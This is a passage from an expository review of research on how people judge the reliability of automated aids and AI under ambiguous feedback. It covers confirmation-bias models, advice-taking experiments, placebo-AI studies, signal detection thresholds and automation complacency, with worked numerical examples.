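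The slides do provide the number of disagreements. The believer should have expected 41 and the sceptic 49, but both got 45. This gives the believer a slight reason to think less of the detector and the sceptic a slight reason to think more of it. If both use the evidence from the 100 slides correctly, their estimates move a little closer together. Double counting instead raises the believer's estimate, leaves the sceptic's unchanged, and makes both of them much too sure.

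The excess certainty makes better evidence change a student's opinion less when it arrives. Suppose that each student's first opinion carries as much weight as 20 slides with known answers, so that the believer starts with 19 correct verdicts out of 20 and the sceptic with 11. After adding the tallies from the unclear slides, the believer has 119 out of 120, or 99 percent. The sceptic has 66 out of 120, which is still 55 percent but rests on six times as many apparent observations. If the experimenter then shows the believer ten undeniable errors, the estimate falls to 119 out of 130, or 92 percent. Without the unclear slides, the same ten errors would have cut it to 19 out of 30, or 63 percent. This simple count leaves out any extra weight that people give to errors on easy items.

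### What the formal models prove

The economics paper *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models the same mistake in a more general form. A person wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and receives a long series of signals, each more likely to point to the true hypothesis than to the false one. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, they misread it as support with a fixed probability. They don't know that they do this, and they update their beliefs correctly on what they think they saw.

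Rabin and Schrag prove that such a person is overconfident. Someone who knew about the misreading would always give the favoured hypothesis a lower probability than the person does. The favoured hypothesis may even be more likely to be false than true. For example, a student might lean toward "this is a good detector" for a whole session and misread a third of the signs against it. If the student records 52 signs in its favour and 48 against, the student still leans slightly in its favour. But those 48 are only the two-thirds that the student read correctly, so there were probably about 72 signs against the detector and 28 in its favour.

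*First Impressions Matter* shows that a person can become almost certain of a false hypothesis even with an infinite amount of evidence. According to an earlier version of the paper, this can happen only if the bias is strong enough, and even then it is not inevitable.

Suppose three in four signals point to the truth, but a person has come to favour the false hypothesis. Out of 100 signals, 75 will contradict the person's view and 25 will support it. If the person misreads a third of the 75, the evidence will appear evenly balanced. If they misread more than a third, it will appear to favour the false hypothesis, and further evidence will make them more certain of it. When only 60 percent of signals point to the truth, misreading one in six contrary signals is enough to make the evidence appear balanced. A smaller bias can therefore cancel out weaker evidence, and unclear slides provide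 very weak evidence.

The signals in this model have a definite meaning, which the person gets wrong. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, come closer to the slide task by making some of the signals ambiguous. The person interprets each signal according to their current belief, then forms a new belief from the series of interpreted signals. The believer and the sceptic did a version of this with their tallies. Fryer and colleagues call it "double updating" and prove that it leads to confirmation bias, and that two people who see the same signals can end up with beliefs further apart than when they began.

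The share of ambiguous signals has the same role here that misreading had earlier. Suppose a third of all signals are ambiguous and three-quarters of the clear ones point to the truth. Of 100 signals, about 50 are then clear and correct, 17 are clear and misleading, and 33 are ambiguous, so people read them as confirming what they already believe. Someone who favours the false hypothesis will count the last two groups as support for it and see the evidence as evenly balanced. If the ambiguous share is any larger, the false belief tends to sustain itself.

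Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with the model. But many people have political loyalties on these subjects and may want the evidence to favor one side. Few students would care as much about a camouflage detector, so the effect could be weaker there.

*Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, an earlier working paper by Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2013), offers a reason why people might remember their verdict on an ambiguous signal but not their doubts. Storing only the interpretation takes less effort than storing the signal itself, though it loses information. They show that such a rule is the best available to someone who cares much more about the near future than the distant future. A very patient person does better to interpret ambiguous signals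 partly at random, by a rule that changes over time. A guard who has to decide about the next alarm may therefore lose little by recording the last doubtful one as false, but a hospital that will use the same system for ten years has more reason to keep its doubtful cases marked as doubtful.

These proofs show what happens to people who reason in a certain way, but not how many people reason that way about machines. The nearest evidence from advice-taking is about human advisers. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) combined a learning model with experimental data on financial advice and concluded that clients use unclear signals to confirm their first impression of an adviser, and that this changes how much they are willing to pay. Financial advice, like the detector's verdicts, is hard to check at the time. But a first impression of a person can draw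 on things like manner and dress, which a detector doesn't have.

### One's own answer as the yardstick

A student who doesn't know the right answers could treat their own as right and judge the detector by how often it agrees with them. This usually makes the detector seem less reliable than it is. A student who is right on 60 percent of slides would rate the 75 percent detector at 55 percent, which is how the sceptic arrived at 45 errors. The same student would rate even a perfect detector at only 60 percent.

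Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their own confidence in place of the missing feedback. If you are certain of an answer, you can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong and trust them less in future, but if you are unsure, the disagreement should lower your trust only a little. This is close to following the disagreement formula, since obvious cases get most of the weight.

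In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. After each answer, volunteers saw a photograph of one of four advisers and heard a recording of that adviser's opinion. The advisers differed in how accurate they were and in how well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final decision was wrong, and the rest got no feedback. Both groups came to value the accurate advisers and those whose confidence matched their accuracy. People can evidently learn how reliable an adviser is without being told who was right, at least when the adviser's errors are independent of their own.

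The method fails when the errors are not independent. Suppose the 75 percent detector and the 60 percent student tend to misjudge the same slides, so both are wrong on 20 slides in 100 instead of 10. They now agree on 75 slides instead of 55. The detector is no more reliable than before, but a student who judges it by agreement would rate it 20 points higher. Pescetelli and Yeung found this kind of distortion in later experiments, where they made the advisers' errors depend on the volunteers' errors. Shared errors are probably common outside the laboratory too, because a badly lit photograph is hard for both people and machines.

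Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people also judge machines this way. American online workers read profiles of people at speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final prediction. In the first experiment, which 301 people completed, nobody ever told them whether they or the model had been right.

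People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 profiles and had mostly agreed on the answer to each. The common answer was wrong on six of them. Lu and Yin wrote three sets of model predictions, which matched the common answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of the profiles. Each set was right on 14 profiles. The model with 100 percent agreement therefore made the same six mistakes as most people. The model with 40 percent agreement was right on those six profiles and wrong on six others that most people got right.

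The three models then gave identical predictions on ten harder profiles. Participants who had seen full agreement followed the model more than those who had seen the least agreement, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it more accurate, competent and reliable. Participants therefore relied more on a model that shared their mistakes than on one that could have corrected them.

It was reasonable for people to judge the model by whether it agreed with their own confident answers. This would have been an excellent test if those answers had been right 99 percent of the time. But most people were right on only 70 percent of these profiles, and they had no way of knowing it. Some of the model's answers that they took for obvious errors were correct.

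In the second experiment, with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 profiles that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. How much participants relied on the model then depended on this figure, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a clear effect. People seem to judge a model by agreement mainly when they don't know how accurate it is. Among those who learned that the model had been right on 80 percent, the ones who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants may have concluded that they were bad at the task. The symmetry between *r* and *s* implies that a disagreement can lower a person's opinion of either the model or themselves.

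A third experiment mixed profiles that people felt sure about with profiles they didn't. Disagreeing with the model on profiles they felt sure about made participants rely on it less, but only if they had also agreed with it on other profiles they felt sure about. It had no such effect on participants whose agreements had mostly been on profiles they were unsure about. The formula doesn't explain this difference, since a confident disagreement should count against the model either way. One explanation is that people who feel unsure for much of a session stop trusting their judgment even when they feel confident. To compare the groups fairly, Lu and Yin had to drop about a quarter of the 402 participants from the analysis, so this result is weaker than the other two.

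People can judge a machine against their own answer only if they have one. Madhavan and Wiegmann reported in 2005 that people relied less on an automated diagnostic aid when they had anchored on their own diagnosis. People who have already committed to an answer will notice every disagreement, and they will tend to treat each one as evidence against the aid unless they think it is more reliable than they are.

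### Blame for joint results

People also have to decide whom to blame when they and the machine do badly together. Douer and Meyer (*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 2020) studied this with 60 engineering students at Tel Aviv University, who worked in pairs on a simulated quality-control task. One student, the actor, judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, while an alert system showed red or green. The other student watched. Each pair completed 100 trials with each of two alert systems. One system was much better than the actor at telling the items apart. The researchers matched the other system to the actor's ability by controlling how much the heights of intact and defective items overlapped.

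After every trial, actors learned whether their decision was correct. Since there were only two possible answers, they could also work out whether the alert had been right. Even so, they rated the equally able system at about 3.7 on a seven-point scale and themselves at 4.3. Douer and Meyer take this to mean that actors saw the system's errors as typical of the system but did not judge their own errors that way. Actors also gave both systems' signals too little weight, especially those of the better system.

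The observers had no errors of their own to excuse. Those who saw the equally able system first rated its ability 5.0 on average, slightly above their rating of the human's, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who had already watched the better system rated the equally able one 3.6. The order therefore had a large effect on the observers' ratings, but it made no clear difference to the actors, who rated the equally able system low in both cases.

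A less psychological explanation for the actors' ratings is that the alert appeared together with the rectangle on every trial, so actors never saw how well they would have done alone. They had a complete record of the system's errors but could only guess at their own unaided ability. People tend to make this guess generously, which is different from shifting the blame for a particular failure.

A study of 35 university students, *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, provides more direct evidence that people judge an aid partly by the result they reach with it. In each of 60 trials, the students used mental rotation to pick which of five images matched a reference image, saw an aid's prediction, and gave a final answer. Trust fell more when the final answer was wrong, even if the aid's recommendation had been correct. An incorrect recommendation reduced trust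 less when the student still got the right answer.

Trust fell most after false reassurance, when the aid confirmed a wrong initial answer. The study compares this to a pharmacist putting the wrong pills in a bottle and a checking system then identifying them as the right ones. The second-largest fall came when the aid contradicted a correct initial answer. A student who is contradicted can keep their own answer and lose nothing, but one who is falsely reassured has no reason to look again. Final performance was worst after false reassurance.

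The number of options may also have contributed. If the student and the aid are both wrong, they must give the same answer when there are only two options, but with five they usually give different ones. Suppose the student is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 75 percent, their mistakes are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong images. When the two agree, they are then correct about 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent in a two-choice task. The students therefore had good reason to trust answers the aid agreed with, and an error in one of those would have been more surprising.

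False reassurance can only reduce trust if the person learns that it was false. Without feedback, a student who keeps a tally of the detector's verdicts will count it as correct.

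## Experiments with ambiguous performance

Researchers have tested whether expectations affect how people judge a machine whose performance is ambiguous. Some measured people's existing attitudes. Others gave people different descriptions of the same machine, or described an AI that did not exist.

People who expected more of a machine may also trust it more afterwards, but this alone is not evidence of bias. Suppose one person expects an aid to be right 95 percent of the time and another expects 75 percent, and each holds that opinion as firmly as if it came from 20 occasions with known answers. After 60 more occasions with known answers, their estimates should be about 5 points apart. If those 60 outcomes are instead so unclear that together they give only as much information as two known answers, the estimates should still be about 18 points apart. Expectations should therefore matter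 more when performance is ambiguous, even if people interpret the evidence correctly. There would be evidence of bias if the two people ended up more than 20 points apart, or if their judgments of single occasions leaned toward their expectations more than the formula for unclear outcomes allows.

### Attitudes and errors in X-ray screening

Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, came closest to testing this with a machine. They asked people to screen X-ray images with an automated aid, and varied how many errors it made and how obvious they were. Each participant experienced clearly good, clearly poor and ambiguous performance.

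Merritt had used a similar task in her master's thesis, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005), which she published under her earlier surname, Drzakowski. In that study, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. In such images, missing a gun that lies flat on top would be an obvious error, while a knife seen edge-on among cables would leave the outcome ambiguous.

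Before the screening began, participants in the 2013 experiment stated how inclined they were to trust machines and took an Implicit Association Test, which estimates an attitude from how quickly and accurately people sort words. *Science-utility and science-trust associations and how they relate to knowledge* describes a version about science, in which people sort some words as science or opinion and others as trustworthy or untrustworthy. In such tests, "science" shares a response key with "trustworthy" for part of the time and with "untrustworthy" for the rest. Someone who sorts faster with the first pairing presumably associates science with trustworthiness. A test about automation works the same way with words for machines. The test may pick up associations that people can't or won't report, since it doesn't require them to state an opinion.

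Implicit attitude toward machines and stated inclination to trust them did not correlate significantly. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with a more favourable implicit attitude trusted it more, as did people with a higher stated inclination, and the two effects were additive. When the aid's errors were obvious, the measures mattered in combination, and people who scored high on both trusted it more.

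Assimilation predicts the result for ambiguous performance, but unbiased people would show it too, for the reason given above. The researchers measured how much participants trusted the aid, which doesn't show how participants interpreted any particular bag. A participant who liked machines might have suspected that the aid had missed several knives and trusted it anyway.

A correlation between attitudes and trust also cannot show that the attitudes caused the trust. People who think well of machines may have less confidence in their own eyesight, or more experience with computers. They may also check the machine less. Drzakowski treated the decision to use an automated screener and the decision to monitor it for errors as separate. Someone who seldom monitors an aid will see fewer of its errors, and could therefore come to trust it more without misreading any outcome.

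Merritt and colleagues did at least avoid a timing problem that affects *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In that study, people who thought well of a face-recognition system gained more from using it to match faces, but the researchers asked for these opinions only at the end, when success with the system could have produced them.

The finding for obvious errors, like Huber and colleagues' questionnaire results, doesn't fit a simple contrast account well. It doesn't rule that account out, because people who scored high on both measures may have started with so much trust that they lost more than others and still had more left. A favourable attitude also differs from an expectation of reliability, since someone can associate machines with good things and still think that this one is often wrong. The test's results can also be relative. *Testing Implicit Attitudes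 Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) used such a test to compare two robots, and preferring one doesn't show how reliable a person thinks either is.

Critics also doubt that the test measures individuals well. A post on the blog Replication Index, *implicit association test*, argues that the scores have low validity and that measurement error could explain a surprising result. Random error usually weakens correlations, so it is a poor explanation for the link with trust but a better one for the lack of correlation between implicit and stated attitudes, which may be more closely related than the experiment suggests.

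In a related experiment, reported in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave X-ray screeners simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the screeners believed was another human. Many participants relied too little on both. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the machine better than the human shifted their reliance toward the machine during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance. This pattern gives no particular support to assimilation, because unbiased people would also depend less on their first attitude as evidence accumulated.

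Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2014), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, had 225 people search for weapons in 200 X-ray images with an aid whose reliability varied. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it rose or fell. This result conflicts with the idea that high expectations lead people to explain away evidence, since those people should then be slow to notice when a machine gets better or worse.

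This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed had caused the aid's errors. Pop and colleagues concluded that people learn more about when to trust an aid if they attribute its errors to something outside it. For example, a screener who blames an error on a crowded bag can learn to be careful with crowded bags, while one who thinks machines are bad at the task doesn't learn when the aid is reliable. The finding counts against the idea that people who expect a lot of machines generally fail to notice how well the machines perform. It doesn't rule out assimilation on single unclear images, because the researchers measured trust and perceived reliability more broadly.

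### When people hear the wrong reliability figure

Experimenters can avoid the problems of measured attitudes by randomly assigning people an expectation. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015) told different groups that an automated aid was 90, 75 or 60 percent reliable, when it was 75 percent reliable for everyone. Participants did a second task at the same time, and worked with the aid over two days in one experiment and four in another.

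At the start, people expected the aid to be about as reliable as they had heard. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90 percent were no different from the aid's actual reliability. Those who had heard 60 percent underestimated the aid until the end of both experiments, even the one that lasted four days.

The two false figures were equally far from the truth, but one lasted much longer. Part of this difference can be explained without bias. An aid that is 75 percent accurate is about 6.3 times as likely to produce a record of 15 correct verdicts and 5 errors as one that is 90 percent accurate, but only about 2.7 times as likely as one that is 60 percent accurate. People can detect a false claim of near-perfect accuracy sooner because each error is so unexpected.

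This can explain why the high figure faded first, but probably not why the low one lasted for days. Over 100 clear outcomes in the same proportions, a 75 percent aid would be about 150 times as likely as a 60 percent one to produce that record. A person who could see the outcomes should have given up the lower figure by then. But participants also had a second task, so they may have missed many outcomes or been unsure about them. Someone who expects a poor aid could count the doubtful cases as errors, which would be assimilation. However, the same process should have helped preserve the 90 percent figure, and it did not.

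A general tendency to underestimate imperfect aids would fit both results. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes such a tendency and suggests that the perfect automation schema may cause it. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, people estimated the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans with the help of various support agents. On average they rated the support as 77 percent reliable, although it was right either 90 or 100 percent of the time. Exact amounts are hard to estimate by eye, so these people too may have judged the support by their own uncertain answers.

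If something similar happened to Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants, it would have lowered the high group's estimates toward the true value and kept the low group's estimates below it. The high group's estimates might then have been accurate only because two errors cancelled out, and the group might not judge another machine accurately.

The false figures made little difference to what people did. There were few differences between the groups in how they responded to the aid's alarms or trusted its silence, and their use of it generally stayed the same or increased. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, favourable and unfavourable descriptions did affect use, though the effect faded with experience. A second task may explain the different results, since busy people often use an aid they don't much trust. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, also found a gap between opinion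 and behaviour in a medical screening task. Personal characteristics predicted how much people said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict whether they used it.

### The same advice from an "expert" and a "novice"

A label can raise or lower people's expectations of an adviser without stating its accuracy. In a luggage-screening study, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) told people that their adviser was a human or a machine, and an expert or a novice. The advice was correct either 70 or 90 percent of the time. At 70 percent, errors by the "expert" machine led people to follow it less than they followed the "expert" human.

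The natural explanation is contrast, because people may expect an expert machine especially not to make such mistakes. To see whether an unbiased person could do the same, suppose someone expects one adviser to be right 95 percent of the time and another 75 percent, and holds both opinions as firmly as if they came from 20 checked answers. After 100 more checked answers from each, 30 of them wrong, the person should rate the first adviser at about 74 percent and the second at about 71. Higher expectations should lead to a bigger fall, but the adviser who started ahead should still finish slightly ahead.

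In a companion study, people who had only read descriptions of the advisers thought the machines more reliable than the humans, whether expert or novice. If the screeners thought so too, the "expert" machine fell from a higher position to a lower one, which the calculation doesn't allow. The screeners may have held their opinion of the machine less firmly, or been prone to all-or-none thinking. Their behaviour could also have followed their trust, since people in the companion study trusted human experts more than automated ones despite rating the machines more reliable.

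The "expert" machine did not show this loss at 90 percent reliability, perhaps because it made too few errors to disappoint people. Hass cites work by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which changes in reliability barely affected trust as long as a system stayed above 90 percent, but had a growing effect below that.

The experiment with simulated scans, however, found no difference in how forgiving people were of the different support agents. People trusted the support less and agreed with it less after it failed, apparently to about the same degree whatever they had expected of each agent. The "expert" result should therefore not be taken as a general rule about machines. It also concerns how often people followed advice, which doesn't show how they judged any one recommendation.

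An experiment with video games shows both effects more clearly. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michalco and colleagues showed players positive, neutral or negative ratings before they tried a game. Positive ratings led players to rate a game higher if it lived up to them, but players who had seen positive ratings and then didn't enjoy the game rated it especially low. However, enjoyment is a matter of taste, so there is no correct rating to compare with the players' own.

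### AI that was not there

Kosch and colleagues gave people an AI that did nothing. It was the equivalent of a medical placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that may still make patients feel better because they expect it to.

In the first experiment, people had 45 seconds to unscramble each of 20 English words. Some believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty according to their errors. Others believed that it was reading their stress from a webcam. A third group knew that they had no help. In reality, everyone received the same 20 words in random order. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the descriptions or solved very few puzzles, which left 255 for the analysis.

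People who believed in the error-based AI expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards they still thought they had. The webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. People's average rating of their own performance fell from 4.12 to 2.93 on a seven-point scale, by about the same amount in all groups. The AI had no detectable effect on how many puzzles people got right.

Participants also rated how well the puzzles had adapted, which more directly measured how they interpreted the events themselves. The average rating out of seven was 3.54 in the group without help, 4.00 in the webcam group and 4.30 in the group with the error-based AI. Although the puzzles never adapted, both groups who believed in an AI saw more adaptation than the group without help.

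Participants may have had some grounds for this belief. The words had three to eight letters, and longer ones were harder, so people probably made most of their errors on long words. After an eight-letter word, the next can't be longer and is usually shorter. Random order therefore produces easier puzzles after many errors and harder ones after many successes, as the error-based AI was supposed to. An unbiased person who had heard about such an AI could reasonably take this as confirmation. To recognize the coincidence, they would have had to work out what random order looks like, which few people would do during a word game.

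People in this experiment also never learned how they would have done under another condition. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their performance higher with the AI, but their error rates again did not differ significantly, so experiencing both conditions had not corrected their impression. Because they rated their own performance, not how often an aid had been right, the finding applies to perceived reliability only by analogy.

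Kloft and colleagues tried to reverse people's expectations of AI in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023). They told some people that an AI would improve their performance at telling letters apart and others that it would worsen it, though neither group had an AI. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and their positive expectations lasted until after the task. The warehouse descriptions and the false reliability figures had changed expectations easily, but those concerned specific, unfamiliar machines. By 2023 people had firm opinions about AI in general, and a few sentences from an experimenter may not have been enough to change them.

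A model of the participants' decisions also indicated that they gathered information faster when they believed an AI was present, so even a sham AI may affect how people work. If people work better because they think they have help, their results give them a real reason to think well of the AI, and they would be wrong only about how it helped.

A user's beliefs about a chatbot can change the replies they receive, and therefore the evidence they use to judge it. In a 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who came to see it as caring also found it more trustworthy and better at its job. But someone who thinks a program cares may write to it more warmly and receive warmer replies. Two users can then judge the same program differently because they had different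 conversations, even if both interpret their own conversation correctly.

A more recent experiment used a device with a much clearer output. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did this three times, in varying order: once with no supposed help, once with "predictive AI" that supposedly smoothed and sped up the cursor, and once with AI that supposedly used signals from a sensor under the other hand. The researchers staged a small error while setting up the predictive AI to make it more convincing.

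| Average | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Both stories greatly raised expectations, but the ratings afterwards did not differ reliably. The biosensor's lower usability score was statistically significant in one test but not in another that suited the data better. If the difference was real, the nuisance of keeping a hand on a sensor could explain it. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed small effects, so it does not refute Kosch and colleagues. The difference in tasks could also matter, because people can see at once whether a click has hit its target, and they know very well how a mouse feels.

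In interviews, however, most of the students said they had noticed the AI's support, and they described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster". One liked not having to make such large hand movements, and a few said they had sometimes overshot the target, as they might with a faster cursor. These comments fit the story of AI support, although the cursor had not changed. They also come closer than the rating scales to showing how the students interpreted single events.

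The students had heard the story before they tried the mouse, so they may have repeated it to a researcher who seemed to believe it. An unbiased student could also have noticed that one round went better than the last and credited the AI because they had been told it was on. One student did consider another explanation, saying, "Maybe I was just more practised." But when the interviewer asked about deception at the end, nobody suspected any.

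## How expected reliability affects the detection of failures

People can hold an error against a machine only if they notice it. In the experiments with labels, false reliability figures and imaginary AI, participants mostly judged a machine after using it, so their expectations could have affected which errors they noticed or how they interpreted those errors. Signal detection theory helps to separate these two effects. It treats an aid's error as a signal that a person has to detect, like a soldier in a photograph.

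### The threshold for calling a verdict wrong

A student who reads "absent" on the detector's screen may remember nothing unusual in the photograph, or a vague shape, or a helmet. We can score each verdict by how wrong it looks to the student. Errors will score higher than correct verdicts on average, but the scores will overlap, because a bush can look like a helmet and the student can miss a well-hidden soldier. In the standard model, the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the student's sensitivity, written *d′*.

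The person calls a verdict an error when its score passes some threshold. The neutral threshold lies halfway between the two peaks. When *d′* is 1.5, a person using this threshold catches 77 percent of the aid's errors but also rejects 23 percent of its correct verdicts. We can call these mistaken rejections false accusations.

A neutral threshold is best only if errors are as common as correct verdicts. When missing an error and making a false accusation cost the same, the best threshold lies this far above the neutral point:

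*c* = ln[P(correct) / P(error)] / *d′*

The person then catches a share Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) of the errors and mistakes a share Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) of the correct verdicts for errors, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, uses the same formulas for people who search for a target themselves and shift their threshold after each verdict from an aid.

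Two people can have the same *d′* of 1.5 but expect different error rates. If one expects 5 percent of the verdicts to be wrong, P(correct)/P(error) is 19, its logarithm is 2.94, and the threshold is 2.94/1.5, or 1.96. That person catches Φ(0.75 − 1.96) of the errors, about 11 percent, and wrongly flags about 0.3 percent of correct verdicts. If the other expects 30 percent to be wrong, the ratio is 2.33 and the threshold is 0.56. That person catches about 57 percent of the errors and wrongly flags about 9 percent of correct verdicts.

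Both people see equally well, but the one who expects few errors needs evidence at least 19 times as likely to come from an error as from a correct verdict, while the other needs evidence only 2.3 times as likely.

The effect on the slide task is large. Suppose half of the slides contain a soldier, and the detector is right on 95 percent of the slides with a soldier and 95 percent of those without. A student with a *d′* of 1.5 working alone would find 77 percent of the soldiers. If the same student uses the detector and sets the best threshold for it, and their errors are independent, the student will report only 11 percent of the soldiers that the detector misses.

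### When a high threshold is sensible

Whether the student should worry about this depends on whether the detector is that good. The table shows the total number of missed errors and false accusations each person would make over 1,000 verdicts.

| Wrong judgements per 1,000 verdicts | Aid makes 50 errors | Aid makes 300 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person expects 5 percent errors | 48 | 269 |
| Person expects 30 percent errors | 111 | 194 |

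If the aid makes 50 errors, the person who expects few errors is right to let most of them pass, because catching more would mean rejecting many more correct verdicts. But someone who accepted every verdict without checking would make 50 wrong judgements, so careful checking prevents only two or three in a thousand. Checking helps more when the aid is weaker. With a 75 percent accurate detector, the same student would reach about 82 percent accuracy, which is better than either could do alone.

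If the aid makes 300 errors, the person who expects few of them makes 75 more wrong judgements than necessary. Expecting too many errors from the better aid leads to 63 additional wrong judgements, mostly cases where the person thinks the aid made an error but it was correct.

Outside a laboratory, the two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. A pilot who doubts a correct instrument may lose a few seconds checking another, but trusting a faulty one may lead to the loss of the aircraft. Multiplying the ratio inside the logarithm by the harm from a false accusation divided by the harm from a missed error accounts for this difference. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm, the best threshold for an aid with 5 percent errors returns to neutral, and the person should catch 77 percent of them. Even a correct belief that errors are rare therefore doesn't justify ignoring weak signs of an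 error that could be disastrous.

Expectations also matter much less when errors are easy to see. With a *d′* of 4, the person who expects errors 5 percent of the time catches about 90 percent of them, and the person who expects them 30 percent of the time catches about 96 percent. An experiment with obvious failures may therefore find that expectation has no effect on detection, even if the effect is large for subtle failures.

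A high threshold can also preserve the belief that produced it. Suppose the aid is wrong 30 percent of the time and the person expects 5 percent. Out of 100 verdicts, this person will call only about 4 wrong, so the aid will seem slightly better than expected. Someone who expects 30 percent errors from an aid that makes 5 percent will call about 12 in 100 wrong, which gives them some reason to think better of it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, however, found that too much pessimism lasted longer than too much optimism, the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. Perhaps the errors in their task were easier to notice than a *d′* of 1.5 implies.

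### Not looking, not registering and explaining away

The threshold model describes a person who sees the evidence and decides that it is too weak. But people can also miss an error because they never looked at the evidence, or looked at it without taking it in. An operator might leave a gauge unread, glance at it without registering the number, or read the number correctly and decide that the gauge must be faulty. A raised threshold describes only the last case, in which the operator explains the evidence away. The other two reduce the operator's sensitivity.

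A low detection rate can result from expecting few errors or from checking few verdicts. Suppose one person looks at every verdict but expects 5 percent errors, and so catches 11 percent of the errors. Another person expects 30 percent errors but looks at only one verdict in five and accepts the rest. The second person also catches about 11 percent. Over 1,000 correct verdicts, however, the first person would falsely accuse the machine of an error 3 times and the second 19 times. An experiment with a single failure and a few dozen correct verdicts has almost no chance of detecting this difference.

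A more direct method is to record which information people open or look at, which identifies those who never looked. Another is to stop the task and ask people what they saw, which helps to separate failing to notice the evidence from deciding to discount it.

### Expecting failures without having seen any

Most people learn what to expect of a machine by using it, but use also makes them practised, tired or bored. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) separated expectation from experience in a simulated air traffic control task. They varied how reliable participants expected the automation to be and had it fail only once, so participants had no earlier failures to learn from. Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability.

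This is the clearest evidence that an expectation alone can change whether people notice a failure, and the effect is in the direction the threshold model predicts. But it doesn't show that people used a threshold. Someone who expects failures may need less evidence to recognise one, but may also look at the automated part of the task more often, and one failure per person isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. In either case, someone who expects high reliability would end up with too favourable a record of the machine.

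The false reliability figures that Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants made little difference to behaviour, but the aid was often wrong, so participants could soon judge its reliability from errors they had seen. Expectations probably have the most effect on the first failure, when the person has no other guide to how the machine fails.

### A spotless or steady record

Chappell reported in 1997 that after a day with a perfect system, people found its first failures harder to detect. A sensible observer would too. Suppose someone expects 95 percent reliability, with as much confidence as if they had seen 20 verdicts, and then sees 100 correct verdicts in a row. They should then expect about one error in 120 verdicts. With a *d′* of 1.5, the best threshold would be so high that they would catch fewer than 1 percent of the errors that followed, but with a *d′* of 4 they would still catch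 about 79 percent. A person may therefore be right to raise the threshold during a perfect day and still miss most of the errors if the system begins to fail subtly the next morning.

A day with a perfect system can also make people stop looking, and detection rates alone cannot rule that out. The best-known experiments on this question compared steady with changing reliability and were reported in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Complacency here means, roughly, that people fail to watch a machine because they assume without good reason that all is well. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer.

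*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the method in detail for 24 adults. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position. When the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

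For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they should supervise it while concentrating on the two manual tasks.

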